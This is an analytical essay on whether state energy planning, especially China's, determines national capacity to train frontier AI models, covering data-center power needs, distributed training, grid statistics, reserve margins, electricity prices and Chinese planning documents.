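# State energy planning and national capacity to train frontier AI models

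## The claim and the electricity a training cluster needs

Training a large AI model means running a very large number of specialized chips on one calculation for weeks or months. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and a frontier training cluster is a group of chips, at one site or several linked ones, large enough to train one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the largest known cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of electricity. That is about as much as 250,000 households use. The paper also found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, reports in *AI data centers* that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months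 since mid-2024.

In the United States, private companies build most power plants, and they do so when they expect a return. Under state energy planning, a government sets targets for power plants and power lines and pursues them through state-owned firms, public finance and project approvals. China does this on a larger scale than any other country, and many commentators have concluded that state energy planning will determine which countries can train frontier models.

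### The claim and its proponents

The fullest version of the claim comes from David Fishman, a Shanghai-based electricity consultant at The Lantau Group, whose views Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *AI experts return from China stunned*. Fishman argued that China has deliberately overbuilt every layer of its power sector for decades. Long-term policy sets the market's rules before investors commit, and public money carries the risk of failed projects. He said the resulting surplus is large enough that planners can welcome AI data centers as a way to "soak up oversupply", and idle coal plants could fill in if renewable projects fell behind demand. American investors, by his account, mostly want their money back within three to five years, while power projects can take a decade to build and pay off. In the same article, Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, described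 energy for data centers as a "solved problem" in China after touring its AI hubs, though she added that she was no energy expert.

Musk made a similar claim at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, saying that electrical power was the limiting factor for AI and that companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on, "except for China". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, had made a more modest point a month earlier, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). He described AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and said China has twice as much energy as the United States. OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap", and *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Tian and Wen, 2026), published in The Straits Times, uses the same phrase. Beijing seems to accept at least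 the premise that electricity matters for AI. Its latest energy plan calls for tying data centers to green power, apparently so that computing will absorb surplus renewable output, according to Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026).

Goldman Sachs, which also expects China's spare power to give it an edge in data centers, traces the country's power buildup to the shortages of 2021 and 2022, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025). Fishman, interviewed by Grace Shao for the newsletter AI Proem, attributed it to fast-rising electricity consumption. Both accounts suggest that the government was trying to catch up with demand from factories and households, and that AI was barely a factor. The spare power is just as useful now, but they weaken the idea that planners foresaw AI's demand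 for it.

Critics also doubt that power is what China lacks. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026) replies directly to Musk by citing the many Chinese data centers that stand idle after speculative overbuilding. Ma has also qualified the optimistic picture, writing in her newsletter that Chinese AI has its own "power problem" because it relies heavily on domestic chips.

The strong form of the claim requires four steps, each leading to the next. Planning has to produce more electricity supply than the country uses. Some of that surplus has to be available at a site where a company can build. Someone has to build a cluster there and fill it with chips, and then use it to train a frontier model. Evidence about the first step comes from grid statistics and from comparing plans and reactor schedules with their results. Connection rules and local permit fights are evidence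 about the second, and satellite images about the third. The fourth depends on chips as much as on power, and forecasters disagree about which will run short first. The weaker claim that planning spares a country some years of delay could be true even if one of these steps fails.

### Units, and a formula for site power

Megawatts (MW) measure how fast a site draws electricity, and megawatt-hours measure how much it uses over time. A site that draws a constant 300 MW for 100 days, a typical length for a frontier run, uses 300 × 24 × 100 = 720,000 megawatt-hours. Real sites use on average 60 to 80% of their capacity, by Epoch AI's figures, because chips sit idle and equipment needs maintenance.

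The 720,000 megawatt-hours are about 0.016% of a year's electricity generation in the United States. This estimate is based on China's 2025 generation of 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours, which Tian and Wen put at 2.4 times the American total. Even a run at 10 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW) would take about half a percent. Any large economy has enough energy for a training run. The hard part is delivering enough power to one place, at every hour of the day, by the date the chips arrive.

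Installed capacity is the most that power plants could generate under ideal conditions, while firm capacity is the part that the grid can rely on at the hour of highest demand. A solar farm without batteries counts in full toward installed capacity but adds almost nothing to firm capacity if demand peaks on a winter evening. The reserve margin is the capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak, so it can look very large if it includes all solar capacity. Fishman puts China's margin at 80% or more at all times, yet the country ran short of power in 2021 and 2022. Both can be true only if much of the capacity could not run when people needed it.

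IT power is the electricity that reaches a site's computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the site's total power use divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and losses add 20% to IT power. Companies do not always specify whether they are announcing IT power or total power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, so "one gigawatt" can describe sites with quite different amounts of computing.

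Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ low-precision (8-bit) operations per second. Because the unit measures only peak speed, two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a good deal in memory and in how fast their chips exchange data.

The power a site needs then follows from a short formula:

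Site power = number of chips × watts per chip, including server overhead × PUE

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. To cover the processors, storage and network switches around it, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies by 1.82, a ratio taken from the specifications of Nvidia's own H100 server. That makes 1,274 watts per chip, or 127 MW of IT power for a cluster of 100,000. The site needs 145 MW with a PUE of 1.14, the 2023 average for specialized AI facilities, and 153 MW with a PUE of 1.2. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1,500 watts each, which is similar but only weak confirmation because they estimate power by the same method. Epoch AI's newer procedure adds another 14% for computing equipment outside the servers, which would raise the 153 MW figure to about 174 MW.

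The formula can also be reversed to find how many chips a gigawatt can support. Nvidia sells its later chips in racks of 72. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* starts from 132 kilowatts for a GB200 rack, adds 10% for other computing equipment, applies a PUE of 1.35, and arrives at 196 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt site could then run about 5,100 racks, or 367,000 chips, which have the capacity of roughly 930,000 H100s. The same gigawatt would support only about 650,000 actual H100s at a PUE of 1.2. For the current Vera Rubin generation, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for every 1,152 chips, or about 230,000 chips per gigawatt. Nvidia advertises that these train models with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation. If that held in general, a gigawatt of them would do about two and a half times the training work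 of a gigawatt of GB200s.

The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends heavily on the chips. Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt in leading systems improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. Cheap and plentiful power could help China, since a country with less efficient chips can make up some of the difference by using more electricity. But it still needs enough chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's big site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

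### What a site needs besides power plants

A data center can use surplus power from elsewhere on the national grid only if lines and equipment can deliver it. High-voltage transmission lines have to reach the area and have spare capacity. According to Epoch AI, the largest American lines, at 765 kilovolts, carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, while some direct-current lines in China, India and the European Union carry more than 10 GW. At the site, transformers in a substation lower the voltage. The site also needs land around the buildings for cooling units and backup generators, and a fiber-optic connection to the rest of the company's network.

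The grid must also be able to tolerate the load. Thousands of chips that start and stop together can swing a site's demand by hundreds of megawatts. To reduce these swings at one of its Fairwater AI data centers, near Atlanta, Microsoft developed on-site energy storage, limits on the chips' power draw, and software that gives the chips filler work in quiet moments. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also attributes the choice of location to grid power reliable enough that the company could leave out on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips.

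The electricity also has to arrive on time. The largest AI data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. In the United States, a request to connect 200 MW or more has taken over 55 months to process. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years, according to International Energy Agency figures that Tian and Wen cite. A company with chips on order will therefore pay a lot for an early connection date, or install its own gas turbines while it waits, as xAI did in Memphis. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that this is why AI developers talk about "time to power". Fishman calls grid connection a "non-issue" in China. If that is right, the difference in waiting time probably matters more than the gap in total generation.

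Distance from customers matters much less for training than for most other uses of a data center, because nobody waits for an answer while a model trains. The data is sent to the site once, the chips work for months, and the finished model is a file that can be copied anywhere. A training site can therefore go wherever there is power, including the inland regions to which China has steered data centers since 2022 under its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme. When a model serves users, every request makes a round trip. A signal in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a user 2,000 km away waits at least an extra 20 milliseconds for each exchange, which is a nuisance in a voice call and unacceptable in a trading system. Some customers must also keep their data within a given country. Distance matters less for chatbots, since the first words of an answer often take seconds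 and Epoch AI estimates that a network of scattered sites would save users about 25 milliseconds at best.

### Splitting one training run between sites

A company that cannot find a gigawatt of power in one place might find it spread across five sites, which would considerably weaken the second link in the chain. Whether splitting the power this way helps depends on how the chips work together. In ordinary training, all the chips use the same version of the model. Each chip processes part of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change (the gradient), and all the chips pool their results before the next batch begins. One slow connection delays all the chips, so developers have preferred to keep them together.

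Epoch AI considered a scenario in which a developer kept this method and spread 10 GW of chips over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW of idle capacity, on a fiber network 4,800 km long. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Larger batches help only up to a point, which Epoch AI extrapolates to 1.1 billion tokens for a run of this size. At that batch size, the run takes about 1.8 million batches, each of which must finish in 4.8 seconds for the run to end within 100 days. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites must finish each exchange of gradients in about 250 milliseconds. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross the fiber. The gradient, at 16 bits per parameter, is about 1.15 petabits, which a connection of 6 petabits per second carries in about 190 milliseconds.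 Together, these times fall just within the limit. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

No company has built such a network, and each of its links would need thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The result also depends on the extrapolated batch size. If the useful batch were ten times smaller, each batch would take half a second to process, and in the worst case the same exchange would lengthen the run by almost half. The calculation is still hard to fault as a demonstration that no physical law forbids training over such a network.

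Another method cuts the traffic itself. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains alone for a number of steps, H, before it reports to the others. With M sites, the combined update is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_old is the shared set of parameters at the last exchange and θ_m is the set that site m has reached on its own. A coordinating program treats Δ as if it were a gradient, updates the shared model and sends it back. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. The risk is that the copies drift apart in the meantime and the final model suffers.

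*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that lets each site run at its own pace, so a breakdown at one does not stop the others. At small scale, up to 9 billion parameters, models trained this way have so far matched conventionally trained ones on standard tests. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, splitting the chips into eight independent groups kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for the best conventional setup. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide.

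Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, and the evidence at that scale is thin. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) reports that the overhead there is not precisely known, although its simulations show only trivial extra computing unless there are many sites with little memory and slow links. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated what long-distance fiber must carry and found that sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 triples the rate of updates, but could not determine how much precision a language model needs late in training. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a real trial in which researchers trained a small model across three supercomputers. After 20,000 steps, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 34.7, clearly worse than the 28.2 for the same model trained at a single site.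 Communication took only 6% of the time, so the network was not the main problem.

Companies have split large runs anyway, using fast private links instead of clever algorithms. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained across several locations and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at one. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighboring buildings, and Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centers 1,000 km apart. In November 2025 Microsoft connected its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites so that both could work on a single training job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that land and power had made it necessary to spread the work. However, Epoch AI thinks projects that train over the public internet on scattered machines are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade.

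Splitting a training run across sites makes it easier for any country to find enough power, and it probably helps the United States more than China, because American spare capacity is scattered and long lines are slow to build there. Moving data between regions costs far less than moving gigawatts. But the 23 gas plants in Epoch AI's example are idle for most of the year because the grid keeps them for its hours of highest demand, and in those hours a data center next door would have to throttle its chips or compete for the same power. Epoch AI doubts that those plants could supply so much. It also expects companies to keep preferring a single campus where they can get one, since split runs have more points of failure and need permits in several jurisdictions, and a future training method might need faster communication than long-distance links allow. It guesses that single sites will grow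 to about a gigawatt, and that runs above 10 GW will use several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Each of those sites would still need its own substation and its own connection date.

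## What national grid statistics show

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times the American total, according to the annual report of the China Electricity Council, the association of Chinese power companies. Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026) carries the report in a machine translation that garbles the council's name. China's installed capacity grew by 16% in 2025, to 3,890 GW, and reached 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026, according to the business news service Yicai (2026). Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* cites figures from the think tank Ember showing that American capacity was about a third of China's in 2024.

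China's electricity output grew by only 4.8% in 2025, much more slowly than capacity, so the average plant ran less. Large plants ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power, 312 fewer than in 2024, according to official figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The figure fell by another 214 hours in the first ten months of 2026. Most new plants are solar farms, which run for only about 1,088 full-power hours a year, but coal and gas plants also ran less, at 4,147 hours, according to *2026年电力行业分析* (2026) by the credit-rating firm Lianhe Ratings. If coal and gas plants ran for 1,000 hours more, they would generate an extra 1.5 trillion kilowatt-hours, nearly twice the highest forecast for Chinese data centers' electricity use in 2030, so China has electricity to spare over a whole year.

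The research firm BloombergNEF expects the gap in capacity to widen, with China adding more than 3,400 GW over five years, almost six times as much as the United States, according to Energy Connects. That projection already looks high, since it would require about 680 GW a year. *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (Lin, 2026) reports that China added 250 GW in the first nine months of 2026. The council lowered its forecast for the full year from more than 400 GW in February to more than 350 GW by October, National Business Daily (2026) reported.

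Spending on the grid is harder to compare. The council counts 639.5 billion yuan (about $93 billion) of grid construction across China in 2025. State Grid, the larger of the two main grid companies, reports about 650 billion yuan of fixed-asset investment on its own, so the two totals must cover different things, and American totals use still other definitions. Physical measures are safer to compare. China added 47,529 km of lines at 220 kilovolts or above in 2025, according to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the wait for a transformer at about 48 weeks in China and 143 weeks in the United States (Flowers and Thompson, *Powering China's data centres*). Even so, Camille Paillard of the International Energy Agency (IEA) told Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, that Chinese grid investment is falling behind, as it is in many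 countries.

Data centers account for a much larger share of electricity demand in the United States than in China. Goldman Sachs estimates that they use about 6% of US electricity. Estimates for China range from 1.5% to 3%, which CKGSB, a Beijing business school, attributes to differing definitions. BloombergNEF expects data centers to account for 38% of growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, but only 6% in China, where factories and electric cars add far more.

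### Two sets of conflicting figures

Accounts of the generating capacity China added in 2025 differ by more than 100 GW, but the correct total for all new power plants is 543 GW, reported by the National Energy Administration (NEA), the government's energy regulator. Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026) breaks this down into 315 GW of solar, 119 GW of wind and around 93 GW of coal and gas, which leaves about 16 GW for everything else, mostly hydropower. The council's total is similar, at 550 GW. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) gives only the wind and solar part, 434 GW in the breakdown above, as "exceeded 430 million kilowatts" (430 GW). Another circulating figure, about 420 GW, is probably either a loose version of the wind and solar total or the 2030 target for long-distance transmission capacity,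 which Zheng's *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (2026) gives as exactly 420 GW.

Forecasts of how much electricity Chinese data centers will use in 2030 differ widely. Wood Mackenzie's base case in July 2025 was 479 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours), with growth of 17% a year. A later report by the same firm raised this to 774 TWh, about 6% of national consumption, according to the engineering institution IET. The earlier forecast implies use of about 220 TWh in 2025, while the later one describes a tripling by 2030, which implies about 260 TWh in 2025 if the tripling started that year. Wood Mackenzie therefore seems to have raised its starting point by about a fifth and its five-year growth factor from 2.2 to 3, so most of the revision comes from faster growth.

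The NEA has since moved to the high end. In October 2026 it forecast that computing would use 800 TWh in 2030, again about 6% of consumption (Wang, 2026, *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势*). The consultancy Rystad Energy expects only 289 TWh, but its forecast includes only projects that companies have already announced (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*).

The NEA's figure of 800 TWh for China does not fit the IEA's global forecast. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* projects that all the world's data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030. If China used 800 TWh, that would leave 150 TWh for everyone else, less than the United States alone used in 2024 (45% of the world's 415 TWh, by the IEA's count). Either the NEA includes much computing that the IEA leaves out, or one of the two forecasts is badly wrong. The difference is manageable for China's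 power system, since 800 TWh spread evenly over a year is a constant load of 91 GW, about 6% of the country's record peak.

### From installed to firm capacity

Firm capacity is the part of installed capacity that operators can count on at the hour of highest demand, and estimating it requires an assumption for each technology. For coal and gas, the assumption comes from the council's reliability statistics, which show that Chinese plants were available about 92% of the time in 2025. Nuclear plants were available 93% of the time. Hydropower plants are also mechanically available more than 90% of the time, but their output depends on water, so the table counts 60% of their capacity. It counts 10% of wind capacity, which may produce little on a still day, and 5% of solar, which produces some power in the afternoon and none after dark. The hydropower, wind and solar percentages are rough assumptions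 for the summer peak.

| Technology | Share counted as firm | Added in 2025 (GW) | Firm part (GW) | Installed, end of 2025 (GW) | Firm part (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 92% | 93 | 86 | 1,539 | 1,416 |
| Hydro and nuclear | 60% and 93% | 16 | 10 | 511 | 327 |
| Wind | 10% | 119 | 12 | 640 | 64 |
| Solar | 5% | 315 | 16 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Total | | 543 | about 120 | 3,890 | 1,867 |

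A record year of construction thus added about 120 GW of firm capacity, less than a quarter of the headline figure, and fossil-fuel plants supplied about 70% of it. The council forecast a similar ratio for 2026, with more than 400 GW of new plants providing about 100 GW of effective capacity, roughly as much as the expected growth in peak demand (Liao, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). If that forecast is right, China's spare capacity will stay about the same.

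The 2025 total excludes 62 GW of new battery storage, which can hold 183 gigawatt-hours, enough to deliver 46 GW through a four-hour evening peak if fully charged beforehand. The slowdown in 2026 is also milder than it looks, because plants other than wind and solar were added at almost the same pace as in 2025. Wind and solar made up 68% of the 250 GW added by September, so about 80 GW came from other types of plant.

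### Reserve margins on a common basis

In Fishman's version of the claim, which Roytburg reported, China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80 to 100%, while American regional grids typically have a margin of 15%. The two figures measure different things. The American figure compares peak demand with the generation that grid operators expect to have available. Operators also typically treat 15% as a minimum target, according to a Bloomberg report in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2026).

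The Chinese number cannot count only firm capacity. Peak demand in the summer of 2025 reached 1,508 GW. Dividing all installed capacity by that peak gives a margin of 158%, leaving out solar gives 78%, and leaving out both wind and solar gives 36%. A margin of 80 to 100% therefore requires counting large amounts of wind or solar at full power. With the firm total from the table, the calculation becomes

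(1,867 − 1,508) / 1,508 = 24%

The margin would be 16% if wind and solar contributed nothing at the peak, and 32% if they contributed twice as much as the table assumes. The capacity figure is from December and the peak is from the summer, which makes China's margin look slightly larger than it was.

Goldman Sachs estimated the US margin in the same way, using what it calls effective reserve capacity. Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025) reports that the bank's estimate fell from 26% to 19% over five years. On this common basis, China's margin is about 24% and the US margin 19%, a real gap but a much smaller one than Fishman described. A margin of 24% also fits the shortages of 2021 and 2022 much better than one of 80%. Lianhe Ratings traces the strain of that period to scarce coal, at prices power companies struggled to pay. Fuel shortages can limit output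 even from plants counted as firm.

### How much of the surplus is spare

Most commentators quote a Goldman Sachs estimate that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity in 2030, more than three times the roughly 120 GW the bank expects all the world's data centers to need. The estimate is based on an effective reserve of 25% of peak demand and continued heavy investment in every kind of power plant.

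Not all of China's 400 GW of spare capacity is available to new customers, because every grid has to keep a reserve for breakdowns and heat waves. The bank sets the critical level for that reserve at 15% of peak demand. If 400 GW is 25% of the peak, the peak is 1,600 GW and China must keep 240 GW in reserve, which leaves 160 GW for new customers. That would still be enough for every data center in the world.

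The second adjustment could matter more. China's peak had already reached 1,508 GW in 2025, and the council expected it to grow by about 100 GW in 2026, so 1,600 GW looks low for 2030. The NEA's forecast that computing will use 800 TWh, or 6% of consumption, implies total consumption of about 13,300 TWh. If peak demand grew in proportion, it would be around 1,900 GW. The 2,000 GW of effective capacity implied by Goldman Sachs's figures would then leave a margin of about 5%, which any grid operator would consider a shortage. But China will probably build more. Five more years at the 2025 rate of 120 GW a year would bring firm capacity to nearly 2,500 GW and the margin to about 30%. Most of the spare capacity in 2030 would therefore come from plants that China has yet to build, and it will exist only if construction continues, especially of coal plants.

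### Why a national surplus may not reach a site

Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* that China's provinces mostly dispatch their own power plants, deciding which ones run each hour, and that the long lines between regions mainly carry power one way. Regional markets that would let neighbors trade at short notice are developing slowly. About a fifth of the electricity China uses crosses a provincial border. The 25 ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines can together carry more than 340 GW, but in 2025 China's direct-current lines as a whole carried only about 52% of the electricity they could have. A province that needs extra power on a hot evening may find little available from the west.

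Western provinces, by contrast, can generate more wind and solar power than the grid can use or move, so operators discard the excess, a practice known as curtailment. Reuters put the national curtailment rate for solar at 6.6% in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier, and the rate in Tibet at 34%. Applied to a full year of Chinese solar output, roughly 1.1 trillion kilowatt-hours, a rate of 6.6% amounts to about 80 TWh. That would supply nine one-gigawatt data centers if it were spread evenly over the year. Most of it arrives around midday, so a data center that relied on curtailed power would need batteries or a coal plant for the other hours. Carnegie China observes that the largest Chinese clusters are in the regions with the most curtailment.

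Most Chinese data centers are still in or near Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Hove said that these cities have their own power supply difficulties and have restricted new data centers. Wood Mackenzie expected Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang alone to account for 148 of the 479 TWh it forecast for 2030. Fishman told CKGSB that local distribution grids are under strain, with hotter summers and new air conditioners raising demand. His description of grid connection as "a non-issue" for Chinese data centers is therefore probably truer of Inner Mongolia than of Shanghai.

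The council had warned of tight supply in parts of the southwest, center and east in the summer of 2026, though it expected transfers between provinces to cover most of the gap. National demand broke its record four times in the third quarter, but supply was ample everywhere, according to China's National Energy Administration (2026). Coal plants generated less than a year earlier. Cooler weather in the east and center made the summer an easier test of the grid than the council had feared. It helped cut household electricity use by 4.9% from the same quarter of 2025, and by 16.5% in Anhui province.

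The American surplus is also uneven. Goldman Sachs found eight of 13 regional grids at or below the critical 15% level of spare capacity, and its analyst Samantha Dart expects almost all of them to be short by 2030. In PJM, the grid region that covers Virginia and much of the Mid-Atlantic, prices jumped in the summer of 2025. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) identifies high reliability risks there, in the Midwest and in the Northwest, but much less effect in Texas and Georgia, where companies plan to build more power plants. Developers in the United States can look for regions with more spare power.

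The grid could serve more data centers if they used less power when demand is highest. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American power plants could serve 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of national peak demand, if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption. At 1%, the figure rose to 126 GW. A customer that cuts its use during the few hours of highest demand adds little to the capacity the grid must build. For a site that runs at full power all year, 0.25% equals about 22 hours of lost computing.

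Without such flexibility, the US margin of 19% is only four percentage points above the critical level, a surplus of about 30 GW nationwide. Goldman Sachs expects data center demand to grow by 35 GW between 2025 and 2027. The Duke estimate leaves out transmission limits, so it is an upper bound, and it assumes that operators will agree to throttle very expensive chips. Still, the potential gain is several times larger than the current surplus and requires no new power plants.

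### What cheap electricity is worth

Chinese data centers pay about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price, by a Washington Post calculation that Zheng cites. That is probably a low price in a favorable location. Buyers in Guangdong, China's largest manufacturing province, paid an average of 0.380 yuan, or about 5.5 cents, in 2025 (Guangdong Power Exchange Center, 2026). *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Baidu's chief financial officer, Henry He, told an investor forum that power cost as little as 5 cents in the western provinces of Ningxia and Gansu, 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai, and 40 cents in some parts of the United States. The last figure is far more than large industrial customers usually pay. Bank of America's analysts found that industrial power bills in China were about 30% lower on average than in the United States,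 according to Reuters.

The widest plausible gap, 3 cents against 9, makes a useful upper case. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kWh

which costs $263 million at 3 cents and $788 million at 9 cents. The difference is about $525 million a year. With Bank of America's 30%, it shrinks to about $240 million. Building and equipping such a site costs roughly $38 billion, so even the larger saving is 1.4% of the investment per year, or 7% over five years.

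If the owner writes off the $38 billion over five years, each month the finished site stands idle costs about $630 million, more than the price gap costs in a full year. An American company should therefore usually be willing to pay three times as much for power if that gets the power one month sooner.

Price does explain some decisions about sites and chips. The gap between 5 and 25 cents per kilowatt-hour within China is worth about $1.75 billion a year for a 1 GW site, which is a strong reason to build in Ningxia instead of Shanghai. Cheap power also makes inefficient chips affordable to run. A chip that needs three times as much electricity for the same work has the same power bill at 3 cents as its rival has at 9 cents. The effect can be large for companies that serve models to users on cheaper hardware. He said that power can make up about 35% of the cost of running a model, compared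 with about 9% of the yearly cost in the example above at American prices.

But low electricity prices cannot supply the chips, and they have not attracted the money to buy them. The largest American technology companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by Carnegie China, even though the American companies paid more for electricity.

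## China's computing and energy plans compared with their results

Chinese planners try to bring surplus electricity and data centers together by deciding years in advance where both will go. The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) is the top-level document and sets the country's goals for 2026 to 2030. Under the plan, the government will continue the Eastern Data, Western Computing program, speed up construction in the national computing hubs, place green power and computing together, and study the case for very large AI clusters. The passages on computing contain no capacity target. The plan also has a heading on building new infrastructure "moderately ahead" of demand and a later warning to officials against building too far ahead, but it gives no test for telling the two apart.

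### From a national plan to a powered site

Ministries turn these goals into sector plans. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's planning agency, and the NEA published an energy plan in June 2026. They expect installed capacity to reach 5,400 GW in 2030, which would mean adding about 300 GW a year, well below the 543 GW added in 2025.

In August China's planners added a plan for the power system with 16 headline targets, only one of them binding. The national ratio of "supply adequacy" must rise from below 1.1 in 2025 to above 1.1 in 2030. The planners do not define the ratio. If it compares dependable capacity with peak demand, China's margin last year was under 10%, far less than the 24% implied by national statistics. The official ratio may exclude plants under repair or account for power that cannot cross provincial borders. In any case, the planners seem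 to consider supply tighter than foreign admirers do. Wang Yongli (2026), a commentator in China Energy News, described their approach as developing power moderately ahead of need.

China's Eastern Data, Western Computing plan created eight national hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) explains that inland centers take work that can wait, such as backup storage and offline analysis, while eastern centers serve users in real time. New projects in the hubs must get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources and reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, according to Energy Connects' *Rystad*. Nationwide, the government wanted operators to use at least 60% of their data center capacity by the end of 2025.

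Provincial governments then write their own targets. Chongqing's computing plan of June 2026 aims for 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027, with part of the city's supply coming from a base in distant Xinjiang. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chinese figures for AI computing usually count 16-bit operations, and an H100 performs about one petaflop of these, so the target equals roughly 100,000 H100s.

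A large computing center takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build, according to *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han), a report by the business magazine Caixin. State grid companies build the substations, so a company can build a computing center quickly only where the grid company started long before. In Guizhou's Gui'an New Area, the local power authorities built a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that the grid companies spent 24% more than planned in 2021–2025. They intend to spend 40% more than that in the next five years, over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion). Data centers use about 2% of China's electricity, so most of this money serves other customers.

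A company that wants a data center enters this process late. Under Inner Mongolia's January 2026 rules, the company usually gets its project approved or registered, applies to the grid company for supply, and receives a supply plan. The grid company then pays for and builds the line from its network to the site. This probably helps explain why Fishman calls grid connection a non-issue.

Cities compete for these projects by offering financial incentives. According to Zhang and Xu (2026), Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, subsidizes computing and electricity and has paid out 1.085 billion yuan from a 2 billion yuan fund, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. Other local governments have offered lower rents, tax breaks and help with housing.

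### Green direct connection

The previous energy plan listed data centers as infrastructure to build efficiently. Carnegie China points out that the new one treats computing as an electricity load that planners must place and supply. Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan* reports that no national energy plan had mentioned computing power before. The planners want large wind and solar bases sited together with computing hubs, and they want eastern provinces to meet 70% of the growth in their energy use from their own production. The 70% target gives those provinces a reason to let new data centers go elsewhere.

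The main new tool is green direct connection. Ordinarily a wind farm sells its power into the grid and a data center buys from the grid, so nobody can trace the data center's power to a particular plant. Under a notice the NDRC and NEA issued in May 2025, a wind, solar or biomass plant can instead send power over a dedicated line to a single customer. In the grid-connected version, the plant sits on the customer's side of the boundary with the public grid, and the site still draws on the grid when needed. An off-grid site has no link to the public grid and must be able to run on its own.

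By the end of 2025, 24 provincial-level regions had issued rules for green power direct connection projects, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026). Authorities have approved 105 projects across all industries, half of them from private companies. Since 2026, several customers may also share one line. A shared project must use at least 60% of the electricity it generates and cover at least 30% of its consumption with that electricity, rising to 35% by 2030, according to GMT8 Press's translation of the rules.

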